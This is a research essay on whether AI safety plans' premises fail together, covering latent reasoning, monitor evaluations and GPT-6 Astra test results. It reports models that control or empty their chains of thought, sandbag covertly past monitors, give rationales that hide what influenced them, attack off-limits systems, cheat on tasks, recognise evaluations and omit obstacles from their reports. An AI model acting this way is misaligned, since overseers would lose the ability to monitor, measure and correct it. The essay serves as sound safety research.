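The threat to monitorability is the most direct, because a model with enough hidden depth would no longer have to write out the long planning that the most dangerous actions probably need. Redwood Research accepts that the model might still tend to write out its reasoning, but expects it to lose this tendency more easily under pressures such as spill-over.

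The elicitation premise is weaker wherever testers rely on reading the reasoning to catch sandbagging. Testers also need to know what a model can do without its chain of thought, as in Schulz's safety case. Redwood Research notes that there is no standard way to measure this. The model may not make a real attempt if testers do too little to elicit its abilities, but heavy fine-tuning may teach it new ones. Testers may not know which methods are fair for an unfamiliar design.

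Latent reasoning is therefore a common cause of problems for monitorability and elicitation, although much of the damage to elicitation would follow from the loss of monitorability. If another kind of monitor could replace the readable text, testers would regain most of what they had lost.

The effect on generalization is uncertain. Overseers would find it harder to tell whether a model behaves well for the intended reason, but its good behaviour wouldn't necessarily carry over to new situations less often. Looped models seem fairly unlikely to break the premise that capabilities improve continuously. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, estimates that a looped model needs about 7% to 18% less training computation to match an ordinary one, a useful saving but too small to produce a sudden jump in capability.

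### Watching a model that reasons in vectors

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) is the most direct test of whether monitoring still works when reasoning moves out of readable text. The researchers gave models questions along with a user's guess at the answer, and monitors had to detect when this hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers also asked each question without the hint, so they could check whether the monitors were right.

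The hints were always correct. If they had been wrong, monitors could have detected their influence from the answer alone, because a model would rarely have reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

All the models were one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two used continuous thoughts, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT gives closer guidance by training each continuous thought to match a particular written step. The tasks were school mathematics and common-sense questions. Some of the models ignored the hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them to rely on hints to varying degrees.

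They then compared several monitors. Some were language models that read whatever text the model produced. Others read a rough translation of the continuous thoughts into words, made with the logit lens, a technique that shows which tokens a vector makes most likely. Another was a probe that read the model's activations as it gave its answer.

The probe did best in most comparisons, whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors. In mathematics, reading the written reasoning worked about as well, because when a hint had changed the answer, that answer contradicted the last step of the working in 79% of cases, compared with 4% of other cases. The text helped much less on common-sense questions, because the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. Translating the vectors into words worked as well as reading written reasoning in mathematics, but the translations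 were mostly meaningless for common-sense questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well monitoring worked depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was readable. Their results on unfamiliar questions are less encouraging. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for every model on a new set of mathematics problems. On new common-sense questions, it scored 0.76 for the model that reasoned in text, 0.74 for CODI and only 0.53 for SIM-CoT.

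The study's largest limitation is that its model is tiny by current standards. It also covers only one kind of hint and no looped models, and it does not establish whether the probe would still work after heavy reinforcement learning. Following a hint is a simple behaviour, and the probe learned to recognise it from labelled examples. Developers would have no such examples of a hidden plan they had never seen, and a plan might leave little trace when the model answered.

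### A diffusion model with decodable drafts

DiffusionGemma provides evidence from a larger model. Google DeepMind built this text diffusion model from Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary transformer with about 26 billion parameters. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model revises each block of text up to 48 times. It carries a draft of the text and a vector for each position from one revision to the next.

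The gap in opaque serial depth between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B depends almost entirely on whether people can make sense of the vectors. If the vectors and drafts are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B. This is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. If people can read the vectors and drafts, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B.

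Each vector is a blend of possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Engels and colleagues restricted the blend to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or words with a similar meaning. Many tokens in the lists of eight made no sense, apparently because the model often assigned nearly all the probability to its first choice and the other seven were arbitrary.

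On an adapted version of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. This is good evidence that a model can have a high theoretical opaque serial depth while little of its reasoning is hidden from its overseers.

Someone can read the drafts without understanding how one led to the next. Any word can change at any revision, and later parts of a text can influence earlier ones, so the order of the words may differ from the order of the reasoning. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not carry over to other models. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards the representations of real tokens, and a different design or a large amount of outcome-based training could make the vectors much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as having high depth. They doubt that decoding internal states can fully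 replace a chain of thought, and they expect decoding to work less well as models grow.

### Decoding continuous thoughts

Continuous thoughts don't have to resemble tokens, so decoding them is a harder test. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to decode them in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Each version used six continuous thoughts per question.

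Researchers first checked whether the models needed their continuous thoughts by cutting the thoughts short and asking for an answer early. On logic puzzles, the models could often give the same answer with no continuous thoughts. Perhaps the puzzles were too easy, or the benefit came from the training and not from the extra reasoning. Either way, the fact that such a model is easy to monitor on these puzzles is little evidence that a model that depends on hidden reasoning would be too.

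The continuous thoughts mattered more in arithmetic. In one problem, a girl spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudoku puzzles. The expected working is $10 \times 3 = 30$, $5 \times 8 = 40$ and $30 + 40 = 70$. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for such steps among the tokens ranked highest for the continuous thoughts. They recovered the expected working for 71% to 93% of correct answers but only 24% to 36% of wrong ones.

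The models therefore seem to have solved most of these problems in the ordinary way. But the method works only if researchers know which reasoning steps to look for. It can confirm that a model reasoned as expected, whereas overseers most need to read reasoning that nobody expected, and the low success rate on wrong answers suggests how hard that is. The models' small size is also a serious limit, because larger ones could learn richer internal concepts that match no single word.

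### Is a loop worse than a longer stack?

Reports that OpenAI used loops in GPT-6 Astra have made looped transformers the most disputed of these designs. Raschka doubts that loops obscure reasoning much. More capable models often write less because they make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, writes about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and Raschka sees no reason to think Sol is that much less interpretable.

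There is also a mathematical reason to treat models of equal depth alike. A suitable 64-layer model can compute anything that a model running 32 layers twice can, because its upper half can be a copy of its lower half. Training might still lead the two models to reason differently. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones of matching size or depth and found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor.

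The main reply is that the number of loops is easy to raise. Making an ordinary model deeper means adding layers and training them, but a looped model's depth can be a setting. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose developers randomly varied the number of loops during training, so that whoever ran it later could choose 8, 32 or 64. The model loops four layers and has two more at each end, so 64 loops send information through 260 layers using the weights of eight. A company could test such a model with a few loops, then raise the number if a competitor overtook it.

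Adding more loops might not gain much. Each loop takes more computation, and Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two brought only small improvements and made training less stable. In the 3.5-billion-parameter model, performance on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight loops, but mathematics and programming continued to improve. Companies already do the most outcome-based training on those tasks, so they may be most tempted to add loops there. Wang and colleagues varied the number of loops within one family of models and found that, on some tasks, more loops made the reasoning harder to monitor under stress tests. Evidence that a model can be monitored with two loops is therefore only weak evidence that it can be monitored with sixteen.

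## Did the premises weaken together in the models of 2026?

If the training and design changes described so far are a common cause, several premises should weaken in the same generation of models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is the best case for checking this, because OpenAI published measurements that bear on most of the premises and outside organisations also tested the model. OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor.

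The four premises did not all weaken together. The monitorability and elicitation premises weakened. Astra's behaviour mostly improved, which supports the generalization premise, but some of the evidence for that improvement depends on the kind of monitoring that had just become less reliable. AI progress on cyber tasks sped up, but that alone doesn't break the continuity premise.

### Monitorability: more control and less writing

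OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, tests whether a model can change its chain of thought when instructed to. Each of more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary problem with a rule about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Overseers want low scores because a model that cannot follow such a rule would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning. Long reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

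One rule required the models to think about anything except the question, which asked for the name of an official with an odd nickname. GPT-5.5 puzzled over the instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes little working memory, so this doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a hard problem. Still, OpenAI had earlier published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, and much of the reassurance it took from that weakness has gone.

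The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It gave models competition mathematics problems, each rated by the time a strong student would need. In September it estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving a problem rated at about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures from AISI's December report as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any model tested before it. AISI had cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. Still, an increase of seven to nine times in one step is large, and it weakens the argument that dangerous planning has to pass through the text, because that argument depends on how little a model can do without text.

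That December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tracks several such properties in tests that AISI ran before companies released their models. The researchers found that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models what to omit in these tests, and it has no figure for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

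OpenAI also tested monitors when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more of them were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in two sets of tasks, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion influenced the model's answer to a health question. In those tasks, Astra gave a rationale that looked independent of what had actually influenced it. A monitor that read only the actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol, but one that read everything generally did worse.

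When OpenAI and AISI instructed recent models to get past monitors in simulated sabotage, the models succeeded more often than earlier ones had. In OpenAI's tests, however, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. The premise has therefore weakened more for misbehaviour that needs little thought than for elaborate plans.

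*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports a result which suggests that giving a monitor more to read can make it miss more violations. In a security simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same family, had broken the rules. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the result gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reasoning may have supplied a plausible excuse for each action. AISI warned that models from one family may share blind spots, a problem that Knight and Leveson found in programs written by different people. OpenAI had for a time asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said that this made its evaluations less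 effective and harder to compare. A company's rule about access can therefore also be a common cause.

### Elicitation: could Astra hide an ability?

OpenAI tested the elicitation premise by telling models to underperform. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that searched their reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company probably could not reliably catch it.

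This is the cascade we would expect from a loss of monitorability. Sol could sandbag as well as Astra could, but its reasoning revealed that it was doing so. Astra's greater control over its reasoning removed that warning. The general-purpose monitor that OpenAI runs on its own systems did not replace it, because it missed almost all the sandbagging by both models on this test. Even before Astra, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looked the same whether the model didn't know the answer or was pretending not to.

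The finding concerns Astra's ability and doesn't show that it sandbags when nobody asks it to. When OpenAI told the model only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught the sandbagging about as often as before. Developers can also still use the remedy from AISI's auditing game, which is to train the model briefly on correct answers. But a low score accompanied by innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of inability when it comes from Astra than it would have been from Sol.

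The system card describes a second elicitation problem, unrelated to concealment. Astra refuses dangerous requests more often than earlier models, and it also refuses some test questions. It scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To get a cautious upper bound, OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the expert score of 80% as a warning level, so whether Astra passed it depends on how one counts refusals. Better safety training had made the model's abilities harder to measure. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in this area anyway, which is sensible when the test is inconclusive.

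### Generalization: Astra behaved better

Astra's behaviour is the strongest evidence against a joint failure. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools they called. A monitor then flagged behaviour as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It raised 34 serious flags for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%), a difference too large to be chance. Minor flags were also less common for Astra, at 13.6% of tasks compared with 19.5% for Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

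How far should anyone trust these numbers, given that Astra is harder to monitor? OpenAI says that it determined misalignment in this simulation by judging the chain of thought. Suppose the monitor catches a fraction $s$ of Sol's serious misbehaviour and a fraction $m$ of Astra's, and ignore false alarms. The true totals are then $73/s$ and $34/m$, and they are equal when

$$\frac{m}{s} = \frac{34}{73} \approx 0.47$$

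If the monitor were a little less than half as good at catching serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol, that would explain all of Astra's apparent improvement. For example, it might catch 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's. Monitorability for unprompted behaviour probably fell by less than that, particularly since many serious actions, such as switching off a safeguard, also appear in the record of what the model did. So the improvement is probably real, but the reduction in serious misbehaviour may well be less than half.

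Several of OpenAI's other tests depended much less on reading the model's mind, because what mattered was whether the model took a forbidden action:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted near a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
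| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, without a policy on asking for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra. It built the third in response to a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which difficult problems of the same kind were central. It didn't train Astra on a copy of that situation. The results are therefore decent evidence that good behaviour carried over to new cases, and a less readable chain of thought does little to weaken that evidence.

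Evaluation awareness undermines it more. In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI set aside every task in which either model had mentioned one and found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check helps, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing that down, and AISI's figures for the Claude models show that unwritten suspicions can be far more common than written ones. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced such suspicions in 41% of its samples, or 51% when the model reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo had three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against alignment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was under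 evaluation, in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's tests.

It is also unclear whether tests make models look safer or less safe than they are in real use. Exame reports that in November OpenAI compared six models and found that they wrote about a possible test in 57% to 84% of attempts at one evaluation, but in 5% to 24% of real coding sessions. One would expect this to make the models look safer in tests, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the OpenAI models that reasoned most about how they would be graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Perhaps models are less careful in situations they identify as fake.

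The same uncertainty affects the least favourable result for Astra, which came from outside OpenAI. AISI put models in a simulated cyber exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra went beyond its task and completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The system card instead reports 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated. The result matters less if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, which AISI was still investigating. Either way, Astra seems to follow stated limits well but to be less reliable about limits it has to infer, and agents on long tasks will meet many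 limits that nobody wrote down.

### Did the improvement last?

OpenAI's models mostly do better than others in later tests of cheating. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often agents cheat on tasks. TechRadar reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model in the tracker. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. This is a large improvement on the results in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, where all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to break the rules of AISI's cyber tests.

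But the ranking depends heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also measures how often models take improper shortcuts. IT Brew reports in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that index must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time. The two benchmarks use different tasks and may cover different model versions, so their results don't contradict each other, but a rate below 1% on 25 scenarios doesn't show that a model is honest in general.

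GPT-6.2 Astra also continued its predecessor's pattern. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles in reports on its work. Thezvi argues that equal scores indicate a regression, because the same tests are more misleading when the model is more capable. This is right for any test that relies on the model's own account of what it did, but it goes a little too far as a general claim, since some of the tests count the model's actions.

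The evidence from 2026 thus supports the generalization premise for behaviours that developers know how to test. But the premise also covers longer and higher-stakes work, where developers have the fewest tests and depend most on monitoring to learn what the model is doing.

### Continuity: faster by the calendar

AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of the cyber tasks a model can finish alone. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, its estimate had fallen to under five months, and AISI says the strongest models since then have improved even faster, as ITPro reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every five months makes tasks about 5.3 times as long after a year, compared with about 2.8 times when doubling takes eight months.

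That is alarming for anyone defending a computer network, but the continuity premise is about progress relative to inputs rather than time. If AI agents help with the research and effort grows faster, task length can also grow faster without jumping relative to effort.

Research effort has certainly risen. According to the Russian business magazine Инк's summary of a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister in November, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These large increases in an input could explain much of the acceleration, but the figures could also overstate the rise in effective research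 effort. An hour of an agent's work may accomplish much less than an hour of a researcher's, experiments still need scarce computing hardware, and much of the data comes from the companies' own estimates. Without a good measure of effective research effort, nobody can check the premise properly.

Astra's ability to do mathematics without writing out its reasoning is a better candidate for a discontinuity. Going from 6 minutes to 40 is nearly three doublings between one set of models and the next. Google DeepMind's version of the premise allows for jumps in narrow skills, and this is one, but chain-of-thought monitoring relied on models being bad at it. A jump in a narrow skill could therefore fit the definition of continuity and still remove a safeguard before developers had a replacement ready.

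### One cause or several?

The explanation that attracted the most attention was Astra's reported use of loops, which could let it solve harder problems without text. Raschka treats the loops as a rumour. Even if the rumour is true, a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, so Astra's depth could be close to that of much older models. Saying more would require knowing how many layers Astra has and how often it repeats them.

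OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That denial is narrower than it may sound, because it covers control and leaves out the ability to reason without text. OpenAI's own research suggests that design does affect the latter. In a study published on November 10, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues examined four factors:

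| Factor | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Better pre-training | Reasoning without written steps |
| Some changes of architecture | Reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over the chain of thought |
| Training on data that models generated | Control over the chain of thought |

The study measures pre-training by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

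$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pre-training is meant to lower perplexity, and doing so plausibly also helps a model reason silently. People leave out steps when they write, so a model can better predict the next line of a proof or a program if it can work out the missing steps internally.

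*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be able to do more without written reasoning, and argues that architectural improvements can add to the effect. If this relationship is as regular as it appears, models will become harder to monitor as perplexity falls, but developers could predict part of the loss of monitorability from a model's perplexity before they trained it to be an agent. Draganover wants every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

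Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Инк's summary of the study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. Even so, the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as companies scale them up.

Astra's training history fits an explanation with more than one cause. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so this was probably not a repeat of the accidents with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Control rose along with unwritten reasoning, but a correlation within one company's models can't show whether one caused the other or better pre-training contributed to both.

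Other companies' models provide limited evidence about the cause. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, and AISI found the same general trend across recent models. A single design choice by OpenAI is unlikely to have caused all of this. Growth in general capability, which every leading company pursues, better explains the breadth of the trend.

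This change affects the premises in different ways and to different degrees, so it is only a loose common cause. Better pre-training lets a model do more without writing text. Reinforcement learning then gives the model more control over the text it still writes, which makes sandbagging harder to detect. More capable models are also better at recognising tests and more useful for AI research, so progress takes less calendar time. Generalization is the exception so far, probably because OpenAI worked hard on it. The company changed its pre-training data, grading and safety training to make Astra respect limits, and Astra respected them on most tests.

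The evidence that a single change breaks every premise at once is therefore weak. The evidence that monitorability and elicitation are linked is much stronger, since OpenAI observed one failing because of the other in the same model. The arithmetic for updating on one failed premise applies to that pair with some force, but only weakly to generalization and continuity. However, general progress is harder to remove as a cause than a faulty design. If loops were the whole problem, OpenAI could stop using them, but no company is likely to give up better pre-training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the properties behind monitorability as weakening across its tests of new models, with no sign so far that the trend will reverse by itself.

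## What would a larger change of paradigm do to today's safety evidence?

GPT-6 Astra and its rivals are still language models that learn first from human text and then from reward. If a company abandoned this training method, much of the evidence for the four premises might no longer apply. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan assumes that no such change will happen soon.

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. Most of their evidence concerns the years up to 2030. They adopt the assumption partly for practical reasons, since they think nobody could design a workable safety plan without a basic picture of how developers will build AI. They define the paradigm by three ideas:

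- Developers improve AI by scaling up computation and data.
- Learning and search turn that computation and data into abilities.
- Better algorithms make learning and search more efficient.

Language models fit this description, and so does AlphaGo, the 2016 program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by combining reinforcement learning with search. The paradigm also includes the tools and agent software that developers build around a model.

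The assumption would be false if progress stalled before AI could do severe harm. Much of the plan's research would then lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger, and Shah and colleagues say their approach would "fail relatively gracefully". The assumption would also be false if a new paradigm replaced the current one. They say many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" if that happens, and they would have to reconsider their whole approach.

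A leading developer acknowledges that a large enough change of paradigm would challenge its continuity premise, the assumption that AI will progress without large jumps. A new paradigm could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, so the rarity of large jumps in other technologies might no longer be a guide. The developer has therefore acknowledged that a single event could overturn two of its assumptions. The same event would also cast doubt on its methods for monitoring and training.

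### Why Google DeepMind expects no rival

Money and expertise favour the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that the cost of training leading models rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Companies have built data centres and trained a workforce for this approach, and a rival approach could not use either as efficiently. As long as the current one keeps working, investors have little reason to fund a slower and riskier alternative. Shah and colleagues also knew of no alternative that came close to competing.

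They accept that this case isn't decisive, because rising costs could make a cheaper paradigm attractive and science has had many shifts that few people expected.

Another weakness of the argument about incentives is that it depends on continued progress. If the current approach stalled, thousands of researchers and a great deal of money would become available for finding another. A stall could therefore cause a paradigm shift, and the graceful failure that Shah and colleagues describe might last only until someone found a replacement.

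### Most of the worrying changes count as continuity

Shah and colleagues' two examples of a rival paradigm are AI that makes minimal use of learning and mind uploading, which would create emulated people. These are so different from current AI that almost anything companies are likely to try next counts as a continuation of the current paradigm. For example, looped transformers use learning and computation in a new arrangement, and outcome-based training on long tasks is more learning.

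All four premises could therefore fail together without a paradigm shift in Google DeepMind's sense. The promise to reconsider the plan applies to such a shift, so these failures might not trigger it. A developer could move most of a model's reasoning out of readable text and still correctly say that the current paradigm had continued.

Shah and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that a radically different training technique could stay within the paradigm, follow its own scaling trend and produce a sudden improvement, though they think this unlikely. But they are discussing capabilities there. The definition groups systems by the source of their abilities, while monitorability depends on finer details, such as whether long reasoning has to be expressed in words.

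### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, expects a much bigger change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to do some things that groups of people do unaided, such as founding a company and building it into a large business. He thinks someone will eventually find a different learning algorithm that can.

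Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The whole brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that same design, unmodified, has produced farming, science and rockets. He classes brain-like AI as machine learning, but thinks its safety problems would be more like MuZero's than like those of language models. MuZero is a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to play games by building its own model of each game and planning with it.

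The continuity premise would fail because the new algorithm would need so little compute and research. Byrnes guesses that an AI could train to human level on something like one consumer graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. The same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast that extrapolates from language models. Byrnes argues that language models reach human level quickly by copying human text, but that this copying helps them little in going further. A system that learns from scratch has more difficulty reaching human level, but whatever gets it there should also take it well beyond.

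His argument about the generalization premise, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), also starts from imitation. He illustrates it with made-up chances that a model will produce a correct proof of some difficult theorem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pre-training on human text | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After outcome-based training | 30% |

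Pre-training multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and everything after it multiplies the chance by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Byrnes concludes that today's models are competent mainly because they do what people would do, and that this imitation also gives them ordinary human decency. A brain-like AI would get all its competence from reward. It would learn about kindness as a fact about people without wanting to be kind, and Byrnes expects it to act kindly only while that served its goals. If so, good behaviour in Claude or GPT gives us almost no evidence of how such a system would behave.

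AI systems would also be harder to monitor. Many safety plans, including Google DeepMind's, rely on AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. Byrnes imagines a strong AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A weaker AI that checks one in a thousand of its decisions couldn't judge that decision without learning most of what the stronger AI has learned. The stronger AI's reasoning would probably stop being readable, though this is an inference from Korbak and colleagues' account, in which models reason in ordinary language because they learned to during pre-training.

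All of this rests on theory and on one existing example, the brain, which nobody fully understands. Byrnes does not defend the graphics-card estimate in the essay, and he calls several of his other numbers guesses. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, though he thinks nuclear chain reactions were arguably one.

Part of the argument is also out of date. Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. He also expects language models to remain research tools comparable to programming software or a search engine. The proof fits badly with that expectation, as does Anthropic's report that Claude did most of the work on about a quarter of its research tasks in August. If AI systems find the next paradigm, they may do so through a vast amount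 of research effort, and the jump relative to inputs would then be smaller than Byrnes predicts. He answers that this would make little difference to the dangers that follow.

He still holds the prediction. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* about the many efficiency gains that have improved language models over the years. He argues that, to the extent these gains are real, they reflect the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, so brain-like AI would not need a similarly long series of improvements.

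### Agents that learn from their own experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, welcome a change that overlaps with the one Byrnes fears. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitation cannot take AI far beyond human knowledge. They expect agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

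The most obvious loss would be monitorability. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to discover more efficient ones. They acknowledge that such agents may be harder to interpret, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents act on their own for long periods.

The generalization premise would be harder to rely on because rewards would come from measurements of the world. A health assistant might earn reward from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Agents would pursue such goals for months or years, looking for strategies that no human would think of. Developers could not have tested those strategies in advance, and the measurements could be the kind of faulty reward that already teaches models to cheat.

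Silver and Sutton propose a remedy. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward, and feedback from the user would adjust the network. In symbols, let $\phi$ stand for the network's settings, $R_\phi(\pi)$ for the reward that a way of behaving $\pi$ earns, and $F$ for the user's satisfaction. The system then solves one problem inside another:

$$\max_{\phi}\; F(\pi_\phi), \qquad \text{where } \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi} R_\phi(\pi)$$

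The agent learns to maximise the reward, and the reward changes if the user dislikes the result. People would therefore object to an agent told to make paperclips, and its reward would be revised, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed, but they think people could often correct mistakes step by step.

In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to align them. *Foom & Doom 2* objects that a reward based on human judgements of behaviour can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught. In the formula above, $F$ can reflect only what the user notices. This objection is serious because the correction works best on visible, slow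 failures, and a capable agent would have a reason to make its failures hidden and fast.

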